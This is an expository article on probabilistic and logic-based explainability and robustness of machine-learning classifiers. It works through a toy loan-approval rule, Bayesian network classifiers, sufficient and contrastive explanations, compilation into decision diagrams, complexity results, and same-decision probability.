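# Probabilistic reasoning about the explainability and robustness of machine-learning classifiers

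## What is asked when a classifier is queried with probabilities?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", or scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Machine-learning methods build classifiers from past examples, and the results are often hard to interpret. A large neural network, for example, classifies every input without giving reasons. Research on explainability looks for the reasons behind such decisions, and research on robustness examines whether a decision stays the same when the input changes slightly. Research in both fields can aim for logical statements, which hold for every possible input, or for probabilistic ones, such as "this decision has an 89% chance of staying the same despite data-entry errors". Probabilistic statements require a probability distribution as well as a classifier, and much of the difficulty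 comes from the distribution.

### Scores, thresholds and the decision function

Most classifiers compute a score before they give an answer, such as a lender's estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay. The answer is yes if the score is at least a threshold T and no if it is lower. The resulting yes/no rule is the classifier's decision function. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, point out that a classifier over discrete features has such a function however it is implemented. Two programs that work quite differently inside can share a decision function, and then every question about their decisions has the same answer for both.

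A bank records three yes/no facts about each loan applicant: Income (steady income), LowDebt (little existing debt) and LongHistory (long credit history). It approves a loan if and only if the applicant has Income AND (LowDebt OR LongHistory). The bank could compute this same decision function with a points system that gives two points for Income, one for each of the others and has a threshold of three, or with a decision tree that starts with Income. The simplest score for the function is its output, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, with T = 0.5.

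The query also needs a feature distribution, Pr(X), which gives the assumed probability of each input the classifier may receive. Suppose that 60% of the bank's applicants have a steady income, 70% have low debt and 50% have a long history, and that the three features are independent. In real life debt and income are surely related, but assuming independence lets us calculate the probability of each input by multiplication.

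| Income, LowDebt, LongHistory | Decision | Probability of such an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | approve | 0.21 |
| (1,1,0) | approve | 0.21 |
| (1,0,1) | approve | 0.09 |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | 0.09 |
| (0,1,1) | refuse | 0.14 |
| (0,1,0) | refuse | 0.14 |
| (0,0,1) | refuse | 0.06 |
| (0,0,0) | refuse | 0.06 |

The three approval rows add up to 0.51, so the bank approves about half of its applicants. This figure depends on the applicants as well as the rule. A bank with the same rule and poorer customers would approve a different share. In *Probabilistic Reasoning for Fair and Robust Decision Making*, Choi (2022) argues more generally for taking the population into account, using an example from fairness. A postcode may stand in for race in one population and be harmless in another, so judging a classifier that uses postcodes requires a model of the people it will be used on.

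### Bayesian networks and naive Bayes

A table like the bank's has 2ⁿ rows for n yes/no features, so thirty features need more than a billion rows. The classic way to avoid such a large table is a Bayesian network, a graph with one node per variable and arrows that never form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes whose arrows point to it. Each node has a small table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

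Choi's example is a paper submitted to a conference. Its true quality influences two reviewers, and their verdicts influence the area chair, who recommends acceptance or rejection. A paper is good with probability 0.2. The first reviewer likes a good paper with probability 0.7, the second dislikes it with probability 0.4, and the chair recommends acceptance after such a split with probability 0.2. This sequence therefore has probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0112. The Bayesian network needs 9 numbers where a full table of joint probabilities would need 15, and the difference grows quickly as the network gets larger.

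Questions about only some of the variables take more work. For example, finding the probability that the chair recommends acceptance means adding the probabilities of the eight complete assignments in which that happens, which gives 0.16. The number of terms in such a sum grows exponentially with the number of variables, and no efficient method is known for the general case.

To turn a network into a classifier, one picks a variable C as the class and others as the features. The score of an input x is Pr(c | x), the probability of the positive class given the observed features. In a naive Bayes classifier, arrows run only from the class to each feature, so the features are independent given the class. Shih and colleagues use the example of an invented university that admits 30% of applicants. One applicant has work experience and good grades, has applied before, and failed the entrance exam.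 These four observations have probabilities 0.96, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.60 among admitted students, and 0.10, 0.11, 0.80 and 0.85 among rejected ones. Multiplying the four probabilities for each class by that class's share of applicants gives about 0.0503 for admission and 0.0052 for rejection, so the score is 0.0503 / (0.0503 + 0.0052), or about 0.906. With a threshold of T = 0.5, the classifier admits six of the sixteen possible profiles, including this one. With T = 0.95, it would reject this applicant and admit only three profiles.

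The denominator in that fraction is the probability that an applicant has this profile at all, so a naive Bayes classifier comes with its own feature distribution. An ordinary neural network classifier supplies only a score, so querying it with probabilities requires getting Pr(X) from somewhere else. Naive Bayes networks are also quick to query, because sums like the chair's 0.16 take time proportional to the size of the network. However, Choi notes that they cannot express many distributions, including the one in the reviewing example. Probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products, are designed to be more expressive at a similar speed.

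### Why this decision, and would a small change flip it?

Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, name two things one would want to know about a doctor's diagnostic classifier: the minimal aspects of the input that guarantee the decision, and the minimal change to the input that would alter the decision. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls the corresponding explanations answers to "Why?" and "Why not?". The "Why not?" question is related to robustness, since a decision is fragile if one small change to the input can flip it.

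Each question can have an answer that holds for every input. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), Income and LowDebt together guarantee approval whatever the value of LongHistory, and a single exception would make that claim false. Marques-Silva insists on this standard because the popular alternatives, which probe a classifier by sampling, can produce an explanation that fits an approved loan and a declined one equally well. Zhang and Darwiche concede that methods that treat the classifier as a black box scale better but give up the hard guarantee.

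When known features do not guarantee a decision, a probability can measure how likely they make it. Income alone does not guarantee approval, because (1,0,0) is refused, but three of the four applicants with Income = 1 are approved. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call this kind of query "counting completions", where a completion is any way to fill in the missing features. The proportion, 0.75, is the probability of approval if each missing feature is a fair coin toss. Under the bank's own feature distribution, it rises to 0.85 because low debt is common among its applicants. The same-decision probability develops this idea by measuring how likely a decision is to stay the same once the missing features are known.

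The two strengths of answer differ more sharply for robustness. Changing Income alone turns (1,1,1) into (0,1,1), which is refused, so the approval is not robust to one change. Suppose instead that random errors flip each feature independently with probability 0.1. The approval stands if Income does not flip (probability 0.9) and LowDebt and LongHistory do not both flip (probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99), so it stands with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

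Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare adversarial and probabilistic robustness in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*. For an input x with label y, adversarial robustness is 1 if the classifier still outputs y under every permitted disturbance, and 0 otherwise. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the classifier outputs y after a random disturbance drawn from a stated distribution. The applicant (1,1,1) has an adversarial robustness of 0 and a probabilistic robustness of 0.891.

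The zero does not show how likely an approval is to survive noise. The applicant (1,1,0) is also one change away from refusal, but under the same noise that approval survives with probability 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.819, so it is clearly less stable than the other. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of the standard tools for verifying neural networks, which report only whether some unsafe input exists. Two networks that fail such a test look equally bad, though one may fail on a handful of inputs and the other on almost all of them. In the paper's toy example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7%) violate the safety property, but a yes/no verifier would return the same result if only one did.

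The appropriate measure depends mostly on where the disturbances come from. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, assigns worst-case analysis to security, where someone is looking for an input that makes the classifier fail, and probabilistic analysis to ordinary operation, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough. In the bank example, random errors turn the refusal of applicant (0,1,1) into an approval with probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. But an applicant who knows the rule and lies about having an income gets the loan every time, if nobody checks.

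The 0.85 depends on the feature distribution, which describes who applies, whereas the 0.891 depends only on the noise distribution, which describes how errors arise, and does not use the 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. If income records were wrong with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the 0.891 would drop to 0.693. Wang and colleagues object that work on probabilistic robustness has taken the noise distribution as given, when in practice people rarely know it.

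### Checking and enforcing

Checking a property means determining whether a finished classifier has it, or with what probability it holds, without changing the classifier. All the computations for the bank so far have been checks. Enforcing a property means building or altering the classifier so that the property holds. Choi's thesis does both, first developing algorithms to quantify and verify robustness and fairness, then using them to learn classifiers with guarantees.

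If the bank wants the approval of (1,1,1) to withstand any single change, it could approve anyone with at least two of the three features. The approval's chance of surviving the random noise would also rise from 0.891 to 0.972. But the bank would then lend to (0,1,1), people without a steady income, who make up 14% of its applicants, and (1,1,0) would still be one change away from refusal.

Similar trade-offs are common in research on training. The usual way to enforce worst-case robustness is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on the most damaging disturbances it can find. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that this can be too conservative and reduce ordinary performance too much. They enforce robustness to most disturbances rather than all.

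### How hard the questions are

With three features, one can answer any question by reading the table, but a table for a hundred features would be too large to write out, so it matters whether a faster method exists. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem (here, the size of the model). They sort problems that seem intractable into classes by the kind of work involved. All the questions below assume that the decision for one complete input can be computed quickly.

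| Class | Kind of work | Example for the bank | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | search for one case | Can one change flip the approval of (1,1,1)? | Yes, Income |
| coNP | confirm that no exception exists | Do Income = 1 and LowDebt = 1 guarantee approval? | Yes |
| #P | count the cases | How many completions of Income = 1 are approvals? | 3 |
| PP | decide whether a majority qualifies | Are more than half of them approvals? | Yes, 3 of 4 |
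| NP^PP | search, with a majority test for each candidate | Is there a value of Income for which most completions are approvals? | Yes, 1 |

Deciding whether a flip exists is an NP problem. Finding a flip may take a long search, but anyone can quickly verify one that has been found. Confirming that no flip exists is the corresponding coNP problem. There may be no similarly short proof, and in the worst case one has to rule out every candidate. #P and PP are the numerical and yes/no versions of counting the cases that qualify. Computing a probability belongs with them because it means adding up the weights of all those cases.

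The superscript in NP^PP stands for an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any PP question in a single step. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, describe such problems as a search in which testing even one candidate requires a count. Finding a small set of features that secures a decision with high probability is a problem of this kind, because each candidate set needs its own probability calculation. NP is contained in PP, and PP in NP^PP. Park and Darwiche report that researchers consider it very unlikely that any of these classes are equal. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, places the same-decision probability in a still higher class, PP^PP, where a majority question contains another majority question.

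A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Barceló and colleagues used these labels to compare types of classifier. For neural networks, finding a small change that flips the decision is NP-complete, checking that some features guarantee it is coNP-complete, and counting completions is #P-complete. For decision trees, all three are tractable. For a perceptron, which is a points system with a threshold like the bank's, the two worst-case problems are tractable, but counting is #P-complete, as it is for neural networks. Moving from guarantees to probabilities therefore adds little difficulty for a decision tree and a great deal for a points system, even though small examples of the two, like the bank's, can have the same decision function.

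These labels describe the hardest instances, and Marques-Silva warns against using them to judge how hard a problem is in practice. Programs for the standard NP-complete problem, finding values that make a logical formula true, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Counting has proved harder in practice. Marzari and colleagues' exact method repeatedly calls a verifier on ever smaller pieces of the input space, and it becomes infeasible even for moderately large networks. For those networks, they use an estimate with a provable bound on its error.

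## Which features settle a decision for certain, and how few changes flip it?

When a classifier has too many possible inputs to list in a table, one way to find which features settle its decisions is to compile it. Compiling translates the classifier once into a logical object that makes exactly the same decisions and is much easier to query.

### Compiling a naive Bayes classifier

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compiled naive Bayes classifiers by treating them as points systems. The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of the other class. In a naive Bayes classifier, each observed feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so taking logarithms turns the score into a sum:

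log O(c | e) = log O(c) + w₁ + … + wₙ, where wᵢ = log [Pr(eᵢ | c) / Pr(eᵢ | not c)]

The university applicant from the previous section starts at −0.85, because the university admits 30% of applicants. Work experience adds 2.26 and good grades add 2.18, while the earlier application subtracts 0.98 and the failed exam subtracts 0.35. The total is 2.26, which corresponds to the probability of 0.906 found before. A threshold of T = 0.5 corresponds to a total of 0.

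The result of the compilation is an ordered decision diagram. This is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "yes" or "no". Unlike in a decision tree, several branches can lead to the same node. The bank's points system (two points for Income, one for each of the others, threshold three) shows how the procedure works:

1. Branch on Income. Applicants with an income have 2 points so far, and the others have 0.
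2. Branch on LowDebt. The running totals are now 3, 2, 1 and 0.
3. Merge branches that can no longer differ. Only LongHistory is left, and it is worth one point. Applicants with 3 points are sure of approval, those with 2 need LongHistory, and those with 1 or 0 are sure of refusal. The branches for 1 and 0 become one node.
4. Delete tests that make no difference, such as the LowDebt test for applicants without an income.

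The diagram has three tests left. It leads to refusal for anyone without an income and to approval for anyone with an income and low debt. It tests LongHistory only for applicants with an income and higher debt.

Merging keeps the diagram small, and branches can merge even when their running totals differ. When only LongHistory is left, every total from 2 up to but not including 3 leads to the same decisions, because the total reaches the threshold with one more point but not without it. Chan and Darwiche call such a range an equivalence interval. Their program works out the intervals from the bottom of the diagram upwards. If a new branch's total falls inside a known interval, the program links the branch to the existing node instead of repeating the exploration.

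The same intervals show how precise the classifier's probabilities need to be. In Chan and Darwiche's example, a classifier combines three pregnancy tests, starts from a probability of 0.87 and answers "yes" if the probability after the tests is 0.9 or above. Any starting probability from 0.684 up to 0.970 would give the same decision for every combination of test results.

The number of nodes at each level is also limited. After k yes/no features, there are at most 2ᵏ branches. The remaining n − k features have 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations of values, and each combination switches from "no" to "yes" only once as the running total rises, so the level has at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 different nodes. Together, these limits allow the most nodes near the middle of the diagram, and its total size grows at most like 2^(n/2) rather than 2ⁿ.

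Randomly generated classifiers with thirty features have a billion possible inputs, but their diagrams can have at most 98,317 nodes. The diagrams averaged about 50,100 nodes when the least informative features came first. The diagram for a classifier learned from real data on mushrooms, with 22 features and around 10¹⁴ possible inputs, had only 43,638 nodes.

### Where compilation blows up

Halving the exponent still leaves exponential growth. Shih and colleagues proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every classifier is unlikely to exist. The difficulty arises when running totals differ slightly and lead to different decisions later. The bank's points system avoids this because its totals are whole numbers from 0 to 4.

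Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, turn this observation into a bound. If all weights are whole numbers, the diagram needs at most on the order of n × W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Rounding the weights therefore makes compilation easier, although it may change some decisions. They tried this on a single artificial neuron, which is also a points system, that used 256 pixels to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. One digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy and two digits gave 98.6%. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

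In more general Bayesian networks, the effect of one feature can depend on others, so a single running total no longer summarizes the features examined so far. Shih and colleagues extended compilation to latent-tree classifiers, in which hidden variables stand between the class and the features. Their general size bound is b^(3n/4) for n features with b values each, compared with b^(n/2) for naive Bayes. Darwiche explains in *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) that researchers moved from naive Bayes to trees and then to arbitrary graphs because each richer type of network needed its own test for whether two partly explored branches are equivalent.

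The newest method for arbitrary graphs, by Zhang and Darwiche, also handles more than two classes. It looks for a small set of hidden variables S that separates the class and the features seen so far, u, from the features still to come, v. The lead of class i over class j is then

Σₛ [P(i, u, s) − P(j, u, s)] × P(v | s)

The sum runs over the possible values s of the hidden variables. The bracket does not involve v, and P(v | s) is never negative. If the bracket is zero or less for every s, class i cannot overtake class j whatever values the remaining features take, and the program can stop exploring. Zhang and Darwiche report much shorter compilation times than with the previous method. However, the probability calculations for the test still take time exponential in the network's width, which is roughly the number of variables the calculation must handle together.

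Even a narrow network can have a large diagram, but *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) shows that polynomial-size diagrams can approximate the classifiers of networks with limited width. An approximate diagram can differ from the classifier on some inputs, so a guarantee derived from it may not hold for the classifier itself.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

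A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation or a prime-implicant explanation. The approved applicant (1,1,1) has two sufficient reasons, {Income, LowDebt} and {Income, LongHistory}. The set of all three features also guarantees approval, but it is not minimal.

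Marques-Silva points out that testing whether a guarantee is minimal only requires removing one feature at a time, because adding features never breaks a guarantee. A simple method for finding a sufficient reason therefore starts with all the features, tries to free each one in turn, and keeps only those that the guarantee needs. For (1,1,1), freeing LongHistory preserves the guarantee, but then freeing either LowDebt or Income would break it, so the method returns {Income, LowDebt}. Trying LowDebt first would have led to {Income, LongHistory}. Neither explanation is more correct than the other, and someone who sees only one might wrongly conclude that the feature it omits was irrelevant.

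A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can flip the decision if their values change while all others stay fixed. The two contrastive explanations for (1,1,1) are {Income} and {LowDebt, LongHistory}.

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. To hit both {Income} and {LowDebt, LongHistory}, a set needs Income and one of the other two features, so the sufficient reasons are {Income, LowDebt} and {Income, LongHistory}. A set of fixed features that misses a contrastive explanation can't guarantee the decision, because all the features in that explanation are free to change and flip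 it. Conversely, if a set of fixed features doesn't guarantee the decision, some change to the free features flips it, so the free features include a contrastive explanation that the fixed ones miss.

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Fewest changes that flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | approve | {Income, LowDebt}, {Income, LongHistory} | {Income}, {LowDebt, LongHistory} | 1 |
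| (1,1,0) | approve | {Income, LowDebt} | {Income}, {LowDebt} | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | approve | {Income, LongHistory} | {Income}, {LongHistory} | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {LowDebt, LongHistory} | {LowDebt}, {LongHistory} | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | refuse | {Income} | {Income} | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | refuse | {Income} | {Income} | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | refuse | {Income} | {Income} | 1 |
| (0,0,0) | refuse | {Income}, {LowDebt, LongHistory} | {Income, LowDebt}, {Income, LongHistory} | 2 |

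In this table, {Income} as a reason for refusal means the value the applicant actually has, which is no steady income.

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them all is often impractical. Joining them with OR gives a single formula called the complete reason. For (1,1,1), it is Income AND (LowDebt OR LongHistory). Darwiche notes that a program can extract this formula from a suitable compiled classifier in linear time, without listing the individual reasons.

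He uses such reasons to look for bias. A decision is biased if changing only protected features, such as race, would reverse it, which is the case exactly when every sufficient reason contains a protected feature. In his example of an admissions classifier, the protected feature is coming from a rich hometown. One admitted applicant has five sufficient reasons, and the decision is unbiased because two of them do not mention the hometown. Since the other three do, the classifier must be biased against or in favour of some other applicant. A second applicant has four sufficient reasons, which all mention the hometown, and would be rejected if they did not come from a rich one.

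Features with more than two values complicate contrastive explanations, because "change this feature" no longer specifies the new value. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, describe an overweight patient aged 55 or over, with blood type A, whom a classifier labels as susceptible to a disease. Changing the patient's weight to normal and blood type to O reverses the decision, but changing them to underweight and AB does not. They therefore use a more general form of explanation that lists sets of values, so that every change outside those sets is certain to flip the decision.

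### Decision robustness and its average

The last column of the table gives decision robustness, the smallest number of features that must change to flip a decision. It equals the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. Shi and colleagues proved that checking whether a decision's robustness is at least a given k is coNP-complete.

On an ordered decision diagram, however, the calculation takes time proportional to the diagram's size. For an approved applicant, it assigns a distance of 0 to the "refuse" end and infinity to the "approve" end. It then works upwards, giving each node the smaller of two numbers: the distance along the branch that matches the applicant's actual value, or 1 plus the distance along the other branch.

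For (1,1,1), the LongHistory node gets min(∞, 1 + 0) = 1. The LowDebt node gets min(∞, 1 + 1) = 2, because the applicant would have to lose both low debt and long history. The Income node gets min(2, 1 + 0) = 1, so one change is enough to flip the decision. The method visits each node once. No path through the diagram tests the same feature twice, so the method never counts a change twice or gives a feature two values.

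Model robustness is the average decision robustness over all possible inputs. Seven of the bank's eight decisions have a robustness of 1 and one has a robustness of 2, so the average is 1.125. This treats all eight kinds of applicant as equally common. Under the bank's feature distribution, only 6% of applicants are (0,0,0), the kind with a robustness of 2, so the average falls to 1.06.

Computing the average is #P-hard because it involves counting how many inputs have each level of robustness. Shi and colleagues count them by starting with all inputs that receive a given decision, keeping only those that no single change can move out of the set, and repeating. Of the bank's five refusals, only (0,0,0) survives the first round and none survives the second, so four have a robustness of 1 and one has a robustness of 2. A compiled classifier makes each elementary operation fast, but the intermediate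 sets can become harder to represent with each round, so the full calculation can still take exponential time.

### Two neural networks with similar accuracy

Shi and colleagues applied these methods to neural networks that take black-and-white images as input. They trained the networks in the usual way, then replaced each neuron's smooth output with a step function that outputs only 0 or 1. This made each neuron a points system with a threshold. They compiled each neuron separately and connected the results into a logical circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that represents the whole network.

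An arbitrary circuit is no easier to analyze than the network, so a second compilation restricts its structure. The inputs to an AND gate must not share variables, and at most one input to an OR gate may be true at a time. For the bank, Income AND [LowDebt OR (NOT LowDebt AND LongHistory)] meets both conditions. Multiplying at each AND and adding at each OR then gives the approval rate, 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.51, the same share as in the full table. Shi and colleagues used sentential decision diagrams, which are circuits that satisfy stricter versions of these conditions and can be exponentially smaller than ordered decision diagrams.

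The main comparison is between two networks that distinguish a handwritten 1 from a 2 in 16 × 16 pixel images. They have the same architecture and differ only in the random seed used in training. In each network, a 3 × 3 filter reduces the image to a 7 × 7 grid, a 2 × 2 filter reduces that to a 3 × 3 grid, and a final neuron outputs the decision.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
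| Size of compiled circuit | 3,653 | 440 |
| Average robustness over all 2²⁵⁶ inputs | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness on test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The networks are almost equally accurate, but on average it takes more than three times as many pixel changes to flip a decision made by the first network. The compiled circuits make it possible to compute this average exactly over 2²⁵⁶ images, far more than any test set could contain.

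But almost all of those images are random black-and-white noise, which a digit reader will never receive. On real test digits the first network is still more robust, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3. The test-image average is probably the better guide to how the networks would behave in use, but it hides some very fragile decisions. The second network changes its answer on some test digits after a single pixel flips.

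The researchers also computed sufficient reasons for a third network, which distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1 with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a 0, one sufficient reason consists of three white pixels out of 256. As long as those three stay white, the network classifies the image as 0, whatever the other pixels are. It did so even when the researchers filled in the other pixels to draw a convincing 1, which shows that it has not learned what a 0 looks like.

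### Random forests

A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree is easy to write as a logical formula, but combining the votes is harder. Ji and Darwiche combine them with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each take two values and output the larger, then the smaller. For yes/no votes, the larger value is the OR of the two and the smaller is the AND. Sorting eight votes from yes to no therefore produces a circuit whose fourth output is "yes" exactly when at least four trees voted yes. For more than two classes, they compare the votes for each pair of classes in a similar way.

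This first step took at most 7.11 seconds on 19 standard datasets with 4 to 34 features, using forests of 15 to 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4. An earlier method took 3,297 seconds on the slowest of these forests, though on different hardware. With 1,000 trees, the slowest case took 324 seconds.

The resulting circuits represent the forest exactly but do not allow fast computation of reasons. For that, Ji and Darwiche convert them into decision graphs in which a path may test a feature again only among the values that are still possible at that point. They have no useful bound on how long this conversion takes, and in their experiments it was much slower than the first step. They used forests of 9 to 100 trees and explained up to 100 test decisions per dataset. The following six datasets show the range:

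| Dataset | Features | Trees | Seconds to compile each class | Sufficient reasons per decision | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 3.98 | 1.90 |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 3.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 454.7 | 761.00 | 1.73 |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 511.9 | 132.04 | 1.21 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,227.6 | 3.50 | 1.25 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 3,154.9 | 40.33 | 1.41 |

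The number of trees in a forest is a poor predictor of difficulty. The wine forest has a quarter as many trees as the iris forest but took about 800 times as long and produced a graph with more than 2.5 million nodes.

Once the graph exists, a decision's robustness is easy to compute. Ji and Darwiche extract the complete reason in a form where the parts of an OR share no features, and count each feature as 1. They give an AND the smaller of its parts' numbers, because making either part false makes the whole false, and give an OR the sum, because both parts must become false. For the bank's Income AND (LowDebt OR LongHistory), this gives min(1, 1 + 1) = 1, as before.

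Average robustness was below 2 on all 19 datasets, so changing one feature was often enough to flip a decision. However, the measure doesn't account for the size of the change. Decision trees divide a continuous measurement into intervals, and moving from the lowest interval to the highest counts as one change, and so does a tiny step across a boundary. The measure also doesn't account for whether the change could happen in reality, which matters to anyone who wants to give a rejected applicant useful advice.

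### The price of certainty

All these compiled models are small by modern machine-learning standards. Instead of compiling the classifier, one can give each question to a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solver-based methods can handle forests with more trees. Shi and colleagues expect solvers to scale better for questions about a single decision, such as its robustness, but compilation has the advantage for averages over all inputs, which require counting.

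Solvers also have limits. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explained image classifiers by freeing one pixel after another and using a solver each time to check that the decision could not change. The free pixels could vary only by a limited amount, so these explanations guarantee less than a full sufficient reason does. The largest network had about 230,000 neurons with nonlinear outputs. On images of handwritten digits, its explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average and took about four hours each. On colour photographs, they averaged 731 features and took about seven hours. These averages come from only three images per dataset, but a reader learns very little from an explanation that covers more than half the picture.

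The solver's time limit, as well as the network, may have made the explanation this long. The solver had 60 seconds per question, and if it ran out of time, the pixel went into the explanation as a precaution. This happened for all 452 pixels, so the solver never showed that any of them was needed. De Palma and colleagues rightly do not treat all 452 as equally important.

Their improved method lets unresolved pixels change while it tests the rest, which makes real flips easier to find. It took 74 minutes per digit and split the explanation into 207 pixels for which it found a real flip and 249 that remained unresolved.

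Sufficient reasons are also long partly because they must hold with certainty. The bank approves 85% of applicants who have an income, but a sufficient reason for approval must include a second feature to rule out the other 15%. When there are hundreds of features, rare exceptions can add many more of them to the explanation. An explanation that only has to hold with a stated probability can leave those features out.

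## How likely is a decision to stand when some features are unknown?

If the bank knows only that an applicant has a steady income, a provisional approval has an 85% chance of standing after the remaining checks. This probability is called a same-decision probability (SDP), a measure that Darwiche and Choi introduced in 2010 for decisions that rely on unreliable sensors. Choi, Xue and Darwiche formally defined it in 2012.

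### The definition

Let e be the known features and h one possible combination of values for the unknown ones. If a classifier decides on d because Pr(d | e) ≥ T, then

SDP = Σₕ [Pr(d | e, h) ≥ T] × Pr(h | e)

The square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of the outcomes that leave the decision as it is. For a negative decision, the condition is that the score stays below T. The approval of applicant (1,1,1) has the following values:

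| Known features | What approval still requires | SDP |
|---|---|---|
| none | any of the three approval rows | 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.51 |
| LowDebt = 1 | a steady income | 0.60 |
| Income = 1 | low debt or a long history | 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 |
| Income = 1, LowDebt = 1 | nothing | 1 |

The last row is one of the applicant's sufficient reasons. As long as every combination of features has some chance of occurring, an SDP of 1 means the decision is guaranteed to stand.

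### What it adds to the posterior probability

A class's posterior probability is its probability given the known features. The bank's score is always 0 or 1, so the posterior probability of approval equals the approval's SDP. The two differ when the score is a probability, such as the chance that an applicant will repay.

Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, give the example of a computer system with four intrusion sensors. The probability of an intrusion is 0.5 before any readings, and the operator acts if it reaches 0.55. Sensors 1 and 2, the weakest, each read positive 55% of the time during an intrusion and 45% of the time otherwise. The figures are 60% and 40% for sensor 3, and 65% and 35% for sensor 4.

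If sensors 1 and 2 read positive, the posterior is 0.60 and the operator acts. That decision stands only if sensor 4 also reads positive, so its SDP is 0.53. If sensors 3 and 4 read positive instead, the posterior is 0.74, and the SDP is 1 because the two weak sensors cannot bring the posterior below 0.55 whatever they read.

In this example the safer decision also has the higher posterior, but this is not always true. Chen and colleagues describe two other sensor networks, A and B, with a threshold of 0.5. The table compares them with the intrusion example at the same threshold, after two positive readings in each.

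| Network | Posterior | Lowest posterior that the other two sensors could produce | SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion example, sensors 1 and 2 positive | 0.599 | 0.349 | 0.760 |
| Network A | 0.775 | 0.496 | 0.781 |
| Network B | 0.599 | 0.509 | 1 |

The intrusion example and network B have the same posterior and threshold, but new readings would overturn the decision 24% of the time in the intrusion example and never in network B, whose two remaining sensors are too weak to change it. Network B's decision is also more likely to stand than network A's, even though network B's posterior is much lower.

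### Robustness and explanation

A doctor can use the SDP to decide whether to order more tests. If the SDP is close to 1, the results are unlikely to change the diagnosis. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) calls this an "explanation of decisions" because it shows whether the user has enough evidence to decide.

The same formula can also measure how well a few features explain a decision the classifier has already made with all of them. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) uses it to compare the decision on partial information with the decision on the full input. For (1,1,1), Income explains the approval with a probability of 0.85 and LowDebt with 0.60, so Income is the better one-feature explanation.

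When the provisional and final decisions differ, the SDP depends on which one is used as the reference. Applicant (1,0,0) has an income but is ultimately refused. If the bank knows only the income, its provisional decision is to approve, with an SDP of 0.85. As an explanation of the final refusal, the income has an SDP of 0.15.

### Which features are worth observing?

Before observing a feature, one can compute the expected SDP by averaging the SDP over the feature's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the bank can check only one fact per applicant. If it checks Income, it approves the 60% of applicants who have an income, with an SDP of 0.85, and refuses the other 40%, with an SDP of 1. The expected SDP is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.91. Checking only LowDebt would give 0.63, and checking only LongHistory would give 0.59.

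This can favour different features from the usual measures of information. Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, in *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks*, use the conference network described earlier, with two reviewers and an area chair. An organiser wants to accept papers that are good with probability at least 0.6, which are those both reviewers like. The organiser has time to read only one evaluation. The second reviewer's verdict carries the most information about a paper's quality and the area chair's the least, yet following the area chair reproduces the ideal decision for 92% of papers, compared with 90% for either reviewer.

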